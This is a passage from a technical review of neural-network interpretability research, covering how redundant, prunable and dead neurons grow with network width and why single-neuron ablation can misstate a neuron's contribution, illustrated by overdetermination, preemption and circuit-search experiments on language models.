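Casper and colleagues trained ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their standard width. They lacked the hardware to widen all of Inception-v3, so for the larger sizes they widened only one of its layers. They also trained small networks with one hidden layer of 32 to 512 neurons on random inputs labeled by a smaller random network.

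The gain, g, of a set of networks is the average factor by which its number of prunable or redundant neurons grows when width doubles. If a network has 100 prunable neurons at standard width, 250 at twice that width and 600 at four times, the factors are 2.5 and 2.4, and g is 2.45. The total number of neurons only doubles at each step, so a gain above 2 means that the share of prunable or redundant neurons is rising.

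The gain was above 2 except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. On ImageNet, prunability grew much faster than the networks, while redundancy grew at about the same rate. Individual layers differed, with no consistent relationship to depth. Widening only one layer of Inception-v3 added frivolous neurons only to that layer.

Doubling the width also added non-frivolous neurons in every network, though their number less than doubled. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, 200 of them frivolous, and a gain of 2.5. At twice the width it has 2,000 neurons, 500 of them frivolous, so the number of non-frivolous neurons rises from 800 to 1,500.

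Initialisation, the choice of random starting weights, affected which kind of frivolous neuron appeared. The group compared three common methods, which differ mainly in the variance of the starting weights. Among otherwise identical AlexNets, methods that led to more prunable neurons led to fewer redundant ones. In the small networks, the smallest starting weights produced the most redundancy when there were 10,000 inputs, but starting weights made little difference when there were 10.

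A network trained on random labels has to memorise them, since there is no pattern to learn. All the networks of standard width or more fitted at least 99 percent of their randomly labelled images, and their redundant neurons still more than doubled each time the width doubled. A high gain therefore does not guarantee that a network will do well on new images.

Explicit regularisation (techniques added to prevent overfitting) had only modest effects on the trends. The group tested data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights). Learning rate and batch size had no discernible effect. The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) hardly affected prunability in the small networks with 10,000 inputs. It did affect redundancy, which was greatest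 with gradient descent without momentum.

In most settings, these results are averages over three trained networks, but the ImageNet prunability figures come from a single trial at each width.

### Is 2 the right baseline?

A gain above 2 is evidence about training only if an untrained network would have a gain of 2. Casper and colleagues argue that it would. In an untrained network, every neuron in a layer contributes equally, on average, to the variation in the output. Deleting a random tenth of a layer's neurons therefore has the same effect at any width, so the number of prunable neurons grows in proportion to width. They also argue that random weights leave the neurons' activations uncorrelated, so the number of redundant neurons should grow in proportion to width too.

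The argument about redundancy fails when many neurons share a few inputs. The following counterexample is an original argument, not a published result. Take a layer of linear neurons that each compute a weighted sum of the same 10 inputs. The rank of the activation matrix can't exceed 10, however wide the layer is. With random weights and no training, a layer of 20 neurons has 10 redundant ones and a layer of 40 has 30, so doubling the width triples the number of redundant neurons (a gain of 3).

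More generally, if a layer of n neurons has a fixed rank r, doubling its width gives a gain of

(2n − r) / (n − r) = 2 + r / (n − r)

which is always above 2. With a rank of 10 and the widths that Casper's group used for its small networks, the average gain is about 2.19.

ReLU neurons can have a rank above 10 even with 10 inputs, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly. But the published counts use the number of principal components that capture 95 percent of the variance. In an untrained layer with a fixed set of inputs, that number levels off as the layer widens, because all the neurons respond to the same few quantities. The gain is above 2 whenever the number of components less than doubles. Testing on only 1,000 inputs, as the group did for its small networks, raises the gain further, because chance correlations account for more of the variance in wider layers.

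So the gains above 2 in the 10-input networks don't show that training made neurons redundant. To show that, researchers would need to measure untrained copies of the networks at the same widths. The objection is weaker for the deeper layers of the image classifiers, which receive more inputs as the network widens. It doesn't affect the baseline for prunability.

### Clones in the last hidden layer

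In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied a stronger form of redundancy, in which a layer contains several complete versions of the same information. They kept a random subset of the neurons in a trained classifier's last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining, and repeated this 500 times for each subset size. The layer had 512 neurons in the networks for MNIST (handwritten digits, sorted into odd and even) and CIFAR-10, and 1,024 in the network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes.

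Once the subset was large enough, its error on new images followed the rule

error ≈ E + c/√w

where w is the number of neurons kept, c is a constant, and E is the error of 20 of the widest networks averaged together. Making the subset four times as large halves the part of the error above E. Averaging independent measurements reduces their error at the same rate, which suggests that the extra neurons supply new estimates of the same features. A subset of w neurons also did about as well as a whole network trained at width w.

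The rule held above a critical size of about 50 neurons for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. These thresholds are approximate, and another analysis in the paper puts the last two at 64 and 128. Subsets above the critical size had two other properties:

- They still classified almost all the training images correctly.
- Least squares could reconstruct the whole layer from them almost perfectly, and the small errors that remained were nearly uncorrelated from one neuron to another, as independent noise would be.

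Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. At these sizes, the MNIST layer has room for about ten separate clones and each of the other two for about five. Each clone as a whole carries the same information as the others, though the neurons within a clone can all be different and none has to match a neuron in another clone.

Clones can also make a network look prunable when none of its neurons is idle. If every neuron in the last layer contributes the same signal to the class scores, plus its own noise, deleting half of them roughly halves every score. The same class still scores highest, so the label doesn't change. The noise averages out better in a wider layer, so a wider layer can lose a larger share of its neurons. A high gain in prunability may therefore come from this redundancy.

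Clones didn't appear in networks trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, or in ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, even with 8,192 neurons in its last layer. At that width, ResNet50 still misclassified about 8 percent of its training images. In a CIFAR-10 network that did develop clones, reconstruction errors became less correlated until the whole network had fitted its training set, at about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Over the next 20 epochs, the larger subsets came to fit the training set too.

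Width mattered throughout the network. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not lower its error. But when the researchers widened the earlier layers and kept the last one at 128 neurons, 16 random neurons were enough to fit the training set.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks with weight decay and almost no training error. But Casper and colleagues found that redundancy grew in AlexNets even without regularisation, and that weight decay made little difference to the trend.

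Differences between the two measures explain much of this. The count that Casper's group used leaves out the last 5 percent of a layer's variance. If that 5 percent separates two similar classes, a random subset of neurons may lose the distinction, and its reconstruction errors will be correlated across neurons. A layer can therefore have many redundant neurons by this count and still fail the test for clones. The unregularised networks that Doimo's group trained failed in this way, because their errors stayed correlated throughout training.

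Casper's group averaged redundancy over the whole network, while Doimo's group examined only the last hidden layer. Their ImageNet results are fairly consistent, since Casper's group found that redundancy grew only about as fast as the network, and Doimo's group found no clones. The studies don't directly conflict on random labels, because Doimo's group reported no experiments with them. The role of weight decay remains unclear because neither group applied the other's measure to its own networks.

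How many neurons are redundant also depends on the task. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, kept a random 20 percent of the neurons in its last hidden layer, and trained a new linear classifier on them to sort CIFAR-10 images. The new classifier came within 5 percent of the accuracy of one trained on the full layer. Doimo's group had found no clones in ResNet50 on ImageNet. But telling ten classes apart takes much less information than telling a thousand apart, and the new classifier could adapt to the remaining neurons. The result shows that information about the ten classes is spread widely across the layer, but it doesn't show that the original classifier could lose 80 percent of the layer.

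### How training makes neurons alike

*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reviews condensation, one process that produces redundant neurons. During training, neurons in the same layer tend to form groups with similar outputs. This tendency is strongest when the starting weights are very small.

The way neurons become redundant is best understood for early training. When the weights are tiny, every neuron's weighted sum is close to zero, where tanh(z) is almost equal to z. All the neurons in the layer follow the same equation of motion, which has only a few stable directions for their incoming weights. With 100 neurons and two stable directions, many neurons must end up pointing the same way. The neurons gather in one pair of opposite directions with tanh, and in two pairs with z·tanh(z), which behaves like z² near zero. The number of groups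 then grows as training continues, which lets the network fit more complicated functions.

A condensed network computes much the same function as a narrow one, so its extra neurons may be removable after training, but they may still help during training. A narrow network may be stuck at a point where its gradient is zero and every small change to its weights increases the error. Fukumizu and Amari showed that splitting its neurons into copies leaves the gradient at zero. However, the wider network has more ways to change its weights, and some of them may reduce the error. Xu and colleagues found that wider networks spent more of their training at low error, which fits this explanation.

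Dropout can cause condensation even with ordinary starting weights. When some neurons are off, the others must compensate, which favours neurons with similar functions. The review illustrates this with small tanh networks. But Casper's group found that dropout had only a modest effect on frivolous neurons in AlexNets, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the network or the measure.

The extent of condensation in ordinary large networks is less certain. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer showed clear groups, but the first did not. An example with handwritten digits showed very clear groups, but its starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.00000001, far smaller than engineers normally use. In a small transformer trained on 14 of 16 combinations of simple arithmetic functions, smaller starting weights led to more condensation and to correct answers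 on the two unseen combinations. Condensation and correct answers were therefore correlated, but the starting weights could have affected each separately.

Xu and colleagues describe condensation as a tendency and warn that merging neurons can harm a network that is only partly condensed. Merging can also be unsafe even when neurons have similar incoming weights, as with the pairs that Martinelli and colleagues found.

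### How training leaves neurons unused

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) showed that the learning rule can determine how many neurons a network uses for the same task. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. These networks grok, meaning they first memorise the training examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly.

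To measure how many neurons were in use, the researchers took the length aⱼ of each neuron's list of outgoing weights and calculated an effective number of neurons:

(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

The effective number of neurons in a layer of n neurons equals n if all their outgoing weight vectors have the same length, and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. In a network trained using Adam with weight decay added to the gradient, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256. About 84 of the 256 had outgoing weight vectors less than a tenth of the average length.

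This happens because the gradient moves each neuron's weights towards values that reduce the error, while weight decay pulls them towards zero. In neurons with small gradients, the decay is stronger, so the weights shrink. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be equally large for every neuron, the effective number rose to about 254. The network still used the same method of addition, but its accuracy on new examples fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

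The difference grew with width:

| Width | Effective neurons, ordinary gradients | Effective neurons, equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 154 | 254 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 2,046 |

If the remaining neurons count as unused, their number rises from 102 to 1,716 with ordinary gradients, multiplying by about 2.6 each time the network's width doubles. With equalised gradients, the number stays at about 2. Making a network wider therefore does not inevitably produce unused neurons, at least on this task.

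The networks with equalised gradients also withstood the deletion of random neurons better, while the ordinary ones could lose more neurons when the researchers chose which to prune. Random ablation would therefore tend to make a network with no idle neurons look more prunable than one in which a third are nearly idle.

Addition modulo 31 is a very small problem, but the researchers also found the effect on several other small tasks and in a transformer with a wide MLP. Equalising the gradients changed little in networks that already distributed computation across most neurons.

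### Redundant neurons in language models

Dalvi and colleagues reported the highest counts in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). They grouped neurons with strongly correlated activations and kept one at random from each group. This let them discard 85 percent of the neurons in BERT and 92 percent of those in XLNet, two older language models, without lowering average accuracy across their tasks.

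These neurons are entries in each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. A transformer layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so an entry often resembles the same entry one layer earlier, and many of the groups combined neurons from neighbouring layers. The accuracy was measured on separate classifiers trained on the remaining neurons. The figures show that most of the entries add nothing for those classifiers, but BERT itself might still need them.

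In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) applied the 95 percent rule to MLP neurons in the last layer of five GPT-2 and Pythia models. They compared the groups of neurons that most influenced predictions of rare tokens with random groups of the same size. The table gives the number of components needed per neuron.

| Model | Random neurons | Rare-token neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
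| Pythia 1.4B | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.81 |

By this count, only 10 to 18 percent of the neurons in a random group are redundant. But each group contains only about 1 percent of the layer, so the count probably understates redundancy in the whole layer. If a neuron is the sum of two others, a group that includes it has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both others.

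Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, ran the closest equivalent of the width experiments. They trained Llama-style models with roughly 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, and varied the width of the MLP blocks from one to eight times the length of the token vectors. From the variances λᵢ of the principal components, they calculated two estimates of how many dimensions a block uses:

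hard rank = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

soft rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is component i's share of the total variance. The hard rank depends mostly on the largest components, while the soft rank gives more weight to the many small ones. Suppose one component holds half the variance and 50 others hold 1 percent each. The hard rank is 3.9, the soft rank is 14.1, and the 95 percent rule gives 46. In a layer of 100 neurons, the number of redundant neurons would be about 96, 86 or 54, depending on the measure.

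In the trained models, doubling the width multiplied the soft rank by 1.8 to 2.1 and the hard rank by only 1.3 to 1.5. The extra width mainly added directions with little variance. These are the results for the middle-sized model:

| Neurons per MLP block | Hard rank | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 14 | 135 |
| 1,536 | 30 | 442 |
| 3,072 | 25 | 582 |
| 6,144 | 53 | 1,257 |

The trend in hard rank is noisy. In the largest model, the rank fell from 59 to 23 when the width rose from five to six times the vector length.

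If neurons beyond the rank count as redundant, the average gain in the table is 2.01 by hard rank and 1.99 by soft rank. These are almost equal, even though the two ranks grow at very different rates, because most neurons count as redundant at every width. The gain is a poor summary in such cases, and the number of dimensions in use is more informative.

A low rank can also be a sign that training has failed. When Jha and Reagen moved the normalisation steps in the largest model, nearly all the variance in the wider versions collapsed into one or two directions. Perplexity rose from 27 in the narrowest version to more than 1,400. Almost every neuron in these blocks would count as redundant, but because training had failed rather than because the task had a simple solution.

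### Dead neurons in language models

A dead neuron, one whose activation is zero on every input in a dataset, is both prunable and redundant on that dataset. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for dead neurons in Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and have from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the largest model, more than 70 percent of the MLP neurons in some layers were dead on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Dead neurons were confined to the first half of the models, and larger models had more of them.

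Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly deal with individual words and short phrases. These are limited in number, so a large model can dedicate neurons to particular ones and still have neurons left over. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each responded to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word. Some neurons that seem dead may detect something too rare to have appeared in the 20 million tokens.

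The activation function seems to affect how many neurons die. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and more in the early layers of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2. It suggests that the first three have few because they use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input has no gradient, so its own weights stop learning. SiLU usually has some slope when a neuron's weighted sum is negative, so the neuron can recover. But SiLU also rarely outputs exactly zero, so a neuron that contributes almost nothing may not count as dead.

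Penalizing activity during training can also create dead neurons. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the size of the activations to the training loss, so that most are zero and the model runs faster. At the recommended strength, more than 30 percent of the neurons were dead, and stronger penalties produced more. A neuron counted as dead if it was inactive for one training step of about a million tokens, a much easier standard to meet than Voita's.

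In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) traced some dead neurons to Muon, a popular optimiser for training large language models. Muon collects recent gradients in a matrix M, with one row per neuron. It factors M as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of M's main directions, then makes those strengths equal by using UVᵀ to update the weights.

Updates can still differ in size across neurons. In a layer with four times as many neurons as inputs, the squared lengths of the rows of UVᵀ average a quarter, but individual rows can be far shorter. If a neuron's row in M has length ε, its update has length at most ε/s, where s is the smallest strength in Σ. With ε = 0.01 and s = 1, the update's length is at most 0.01, compared with a typical length of 0.5. A neuron with small gradients therefore gets small updates, so it continues to contribute little and get small gradients.

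Dewulf and colleagues looked for dead neurons in two published models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its update would be very small and its typical activation was below 5 percent of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons (1.1 percent) were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer (29 percent) were dead. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they are unlikely to be neurons that activate for only one kind of text.

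The later layers of Laguna-XS.2 divide their MLP neurons among many small experts, only a few of which process each token. Each expert has fewer neurons than inputs, and in that case Muon gives every neuron an update of the same length. The researchers predicted that the experts would have no dead neurons, and they found none. They call the evidence from published models preliminary because they could not observe those models' training.

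In the researchers' own models, evening out the updates prevented neurons from dying and lowered the error on new text. The dead neurons were therefore wasted capacity, even though removing them from a finished model would probably do no harm.

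## Why can switching off one neuron misstate what it contributes?

Researchers usually measure a neuron's contribution by how much the output changes when they ablate it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the standard reasoning that a neuron was critical to the network's performance if ablating it greatly lowers accuracy or some other score. By the same reasoning, a neuron whose ablation changes little contributes little. Both inferences can fail even in a well-run experiment, because the effect of removing a neuron depends on what the other neurons do and how the experimenter scores the output.

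### Two neurons that can each do the whole job

Suppose two neurons feed an output that can't exceed 1:

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

Both activations are 1, so the sum is 2 and the cap limits the output to 1. The table compares this network with one that takes a plain sum of two equal copies, each with an outgoing weight of ½.

| Neurons set to zero | min(1, a₁ + a₂) | ½a₁ + ½a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
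| Neuron 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the plain sum, removing either neuron has half the effect of removing both, so duplication alone doesn't hide a neuron's contribution. In the capped network, each neuron appears to contribute nothing when removed alone, although the output depends entirely on the two of them.

A language model's output has a cap of this kind because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and two neurons each add 5 to the log-odds of the right one (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities). Together they bring the log-odds to 10, which gives the right word a probability of 0.99995. Removing one neuron lowers the probability to 0.993, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. Measured in log-odds, each neuron supplies half the effect. Measured in probability, removing either neuron alone causes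 a drop of less than one percentage point, while removing both causes a drop of 50 points.

Scoring only the top answer is even cruder, because the right word remains the top answer until both neurons are removed. Ablating either one alone therefore scores exactly zero. Duplication hides a neuron's contribution when something downstream saturates or when the experimenter looks only at the top answer.

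### Large effects from neurons that do little

Ablation can also overstate a neuron's contribution, as in the redundant pair with outgoing weights of 5 and −4. Removing either neuron has a large effect (−5 or +4), but together the two compute only what a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 would.

Nothing saturates here, and the separate effects add up to the effect of deleting both neurons (−5 + 4 = −1), so checking that effects are additive would not expose the problem. Each score is accurate for this network, since the neuron of weight 5 does add 5 to the output. But the score depends on how the weights are split between the copies as well as on what the function requires.

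Zero ablation can also produce a large effect from neurons that hardly respond to the input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 such neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The sum of the neurons' separate effects nearly equaled the effect of zeroing them together, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on ten new questions.

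This would usually count as good evidence that the neurons help to recall capitals, but when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the log-odds changed by at most about 1 percent. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but the experiment provides no evidence that it carries information about any particular capital.

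### Overdetermination and preemption

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis defined an event as causally dependent on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Ablation tests for this kind of dependence. Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this to interpretability and describes two situations in which ablation misses causes.

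**Overdetermination** means that an effect has several causes, each sufficient alone. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw alone. The capped network is a numerical version of this case, so ablating one neuron at a time misses what both contribute.

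Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgment about them. Interpretability researchers can't easily do the same. Mueller argues that simultaneous causes are rare in everyday life but common in networks, where every neuron in a layer acts at once and some are likely to have similar effects. Some of the evidence for this is weak, including the high redundancy counts from Dalvi and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of separate classifiers rather than the behaviour of the language models themselves.

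**Preemption** occurs when one cause stops another that would have produced the same effect. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire after seeing the first pull the trigger. Similarly, a backup neuron in a later layer of a network can stay inactive as long as an earlier neuron is active. The output is 1 with both neurons in place, 1 with either one switched off, and 0 with both switched off.

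These are the same four outputs as in the capped network, so an experimenter who records only the output can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, even by testing every combination. Recording the backup's activation would distinguish them, because with preemption it rises when the earlier neuron is switched off.

Mueller writes that simple ablations would reveal the earlier neuron but miss the backup, which appears only once the earlier one is gone. But if the backup fully replaces the earlier neuron, ablating the earlier neuron doesn't change the output either. In language models, backups tend to make up for only part of the loss, so ablating the earlier neuron has a smaller but still visible effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise warns that ablation can underestimate a component because later components adjust.

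Lewis dealt with preemption by looking for a chain of dependence. The dictator's death depends on the bullet in mid-air, because by then the second assassin has already held back, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. A researcher could similarly trace a neuron's effect step by step towards the output. But Mueller points out that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker and the hiker ducks, ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, one neuron can strongly affect a second neuron, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first makes no difference to the output.

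Mueller also answers the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller replies that networks may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the search would keep missing causes of the same kinds of behaviour.

The other objection is that effects in networks come in degrees, so even a duplicated neuron should have some measurable effect. But researchers usually set a threshold and discard any effect below it. If 100 copies each supply 1 percent of an effect, a threshold of 2 percent removes them all. Mueller concedes that effects in networks are often additive and that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

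### What circuit searches miss

Circuit searches usually use a form of resample ablation called noising, which replaces an activation with its value on an altered prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show how noising fails on an OR gate, a component that is active if at least one of its two inputs is. Noising either input alone has no effect because the other keeps the component active.

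Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out what different searches do when they meet an OR gate:

- A greedy search tests connections one after another. It discards the first branch as unnecessary, and the second branch then becomes indispensable, so which branch survives depends on the order of testing.
- A search based on gradients finds neither branch, because a small change to either one has no effect.
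- A search that trains a mask over the connections tends to keep one branch, and its random starting values influence which.

A circuit with only one branch can therefore have perfect faithfulness but poor completeness.

Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. They ran each search with 30 random seeds, both with noising alone and with noising combined with a test in the opposite direction. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For mask-trained circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs with noising alone differed by about 90 more connections, on average, than two runs with the combined test. This fits the idea that, with noising, the choice between equivalent branches is arbitrary.

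They also found that removing one branch of an OR gate changes the output very little. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their definition of an OR gate largely guarantees it. They classified a connection as part of an OR gate if the opposite test found it and noising did not, and noising misses exactly those connections whose removal does little. The definition doesn't guarantee another of their findings, that OR gates in the name task almost always joined connections with the same function, while AND gates typically joined connections with different functions.

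*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that greedy searches can also return different circuits for slightly different inputs when the underlying computation is the same. A model may therefore use one mechanism for two tasks even if the searches find a different circuit for each.

### The narrower question that ablation does answer

The best reply to these criticisms is that ablating a single neuron correctly tests something narrower, whether that neuron is necessary given all the others. In the capped network, no single neuron is necessary, which is what an engineer who wants to delete one needs to know. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise describe noising as a test of which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour. But a neuron can be involved in a behaviour without being necessary for it.

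The narrower question has a precise form in information theory. *Shannon observables* (2025) considers several sources X₁, …, Xₙ that carry information about an output Y, and replaces one source with a value unrelated to the others or to Y. The remaining uncertainty about Y then rises by

H(Y | all sources except Xⱼ) − H(Y | all sources)

where H is uncertainty measured in bits. This is the information that Xⱼ has and the other sources lack. It is the same whether the replacement is zero, the mean or a random draw. If two neurons both record the result of a coin toss, losing either one raises the uncertainty about the toss by 0 bits, and losing both raises it by 1 bit.

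The formula describes what an ideal observer could work out from the remaining sources, but a trained network's weights are fixed. Removing one copy from the pair with weights 5 and −4 loses no information, yet the network's output still changes by 5 or 4. Actual ablation scores therefore reflect both the lost information and the effect of leaving the weights unchanged, and they do depend on the replacement value.

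A neuron can also be enough to change a decision without being necessary for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in some networks, giving any one of several components the activation it has on an input with the opposite answer (patching) flips the answer, while ablating any one of them does not.

For example, suppose a network answers "no" whenever a score is negative, and two neurons each contribute −½, for a total of −1. Setting either neuron to zero leaves −½, so the answer is still "no". But if each neuron contributes +1 on a "yes" input, patching that value into either one raises the score to +½ and flips the answer. A list of important neurons based on ablation would be empty, while one based on patching would include both.

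Ablating a neuron can have little effect either because other neurons carry the same information or because the neuron does nothing. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (KL divergence measured with natural logarithms). The paper attributes this to redundancy, on the grounds that training spreads each feature over many units. Establishing that requires a further test that removes the shared information from all the units at once.

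### Six neurons that respond to "an"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of these ideas on neurons in a large model, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer from layer 2 to layer 14, and promotes words that begin with a vowel when the text so far ends in "an".

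They first tested the whole group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the model's normal predictions, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. They then kept the six and ablated nearly all of the other MLP neurons in those layers, about 86,000 in total, and the median KL divergence was only 0.053.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 possible subsets under these conditions:

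- They ablated all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except for four "always on" neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts.
- They set activations to zero, and only at the final position in the prompt.
- They used 100 prompts, sampled from those on which the group had already passed tests of being necessary and sufficient.

| Neurons kept, out of the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
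| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Switching off any one of these six neurons while the others stay on would give it a score of about 0.01 or less, even the strongest, in layer 14. But when all six are off, turning on only the layer 14 neuron lowers the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is 86 percent of the reduction from turning on all six. The neuron's apparent contribution depends on which of the others are on.

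Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. These neurons are not redundant in Casper and colleagues' sense, because they are in different layers.

The large contrast between the table's first and last rows follows from how the prompts were selected, since each had to show a KL divergence of at least 0.7 without the group and at most 0.2 with only the group. The selection did not guarantee that any five neurons would do as well as six. The experiment also does not settle whether this is overdetermination or preemption, because an early neuron can influence a later one, and the layer-14 neuron may respond more strongly when the layer-5 neuron is missing.

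The size of the contrast is also partly due to KL divergence itself, as a made-up example shows. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the log-odds of a vowel word over a consonant word, and everything else in the model contributes −5, so the log-odds are 7. Removing one neuron lowers the log-odds to 5 and gives a KL divergence of 0.004. Removing all six lowers them to −5 and gives a KL divergence of 5.0, more than a thousand times as much, even though the neurons' effects on the log-odds are additive and each neuron contributes a sixth of their combined effect.

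The pattern that Shilov and colleagues found could therefore come from turning log-odds into probabilities, without anything saturating inside the network. Their subset tests use KL divergence, so they can't separate these explanations. Either way, each of the six neurons would look dispensable to anyone who scores single ablations by KL divergence.

In another group, a single ablation would reveal one neuron's importance. The group's seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as a filename. Removing just one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

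Both groups come from the minority of predictions that small sets of neurons can explain. With sets of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts. It is unknown how often ablating a single neuron gives a misleading result on the other prompts.

### When the separate effects nearly add up

A second experiment by Yavuz measured log-odds and found much less interaction. It used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and set them to the activations they had on the simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In three models with between one and two billion parameters, this usually made the model answer with the intermediate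 step instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

The effect of a subset was typically about 80 percent of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Only 22 of about 2,100 pairs of neurons interacted by more than the experiment's threshold. The separate effects therefore predicted the effects of groups of these neurons fairly well.

Counting only whether the answer flips gives a different result. Switching off all 12 neurons together flipped the answer for 28 model-question pairs. In 17 of these, switching off either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough to flip it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference for the right answer was modest (log-odds below 4), but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger.

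Arithmetic alone can produce this difference. Suppose six neurons each lower the log-odds by 2 when patched. If the log-odds start at 3, any two neurons flip the answer, so three separate pairs could each do it. If the log-odds start at 9, flipping the answer takes five neurons, and any two sets of five out of six overlap. Whether a group seems to have substitutes can therefore depend on how close the model was to changing its answer. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

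These results help balance the evidence from the "an" neurons, but Yavuz chose neurons in a way that favours additivity. Six in each group had the largest measured effects when switched off alone, and the other six had the largest effects estimated from gradients. Neurons whose effects are masked by a duplicate score poorly on both measures, so they would rarely have been chosen.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested interactions in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The experiment ablated features learned by sparse autoencoders, not neurons. It took eight sets of three features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, and measured how removing them affected features in layer 17 across 200 cells. For three features, the interaction ratio is

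R = |d₁₂₃| / (|d₁| + |d₂| + |d₃|)

where d₁₂₃ is the effect of removing all three and the other terms are their separate effects. The average was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. The table compares these figures with three simple networks in which every activation is 1.

| Network | Ratio for two | Ratio for three |
|---|---|---|
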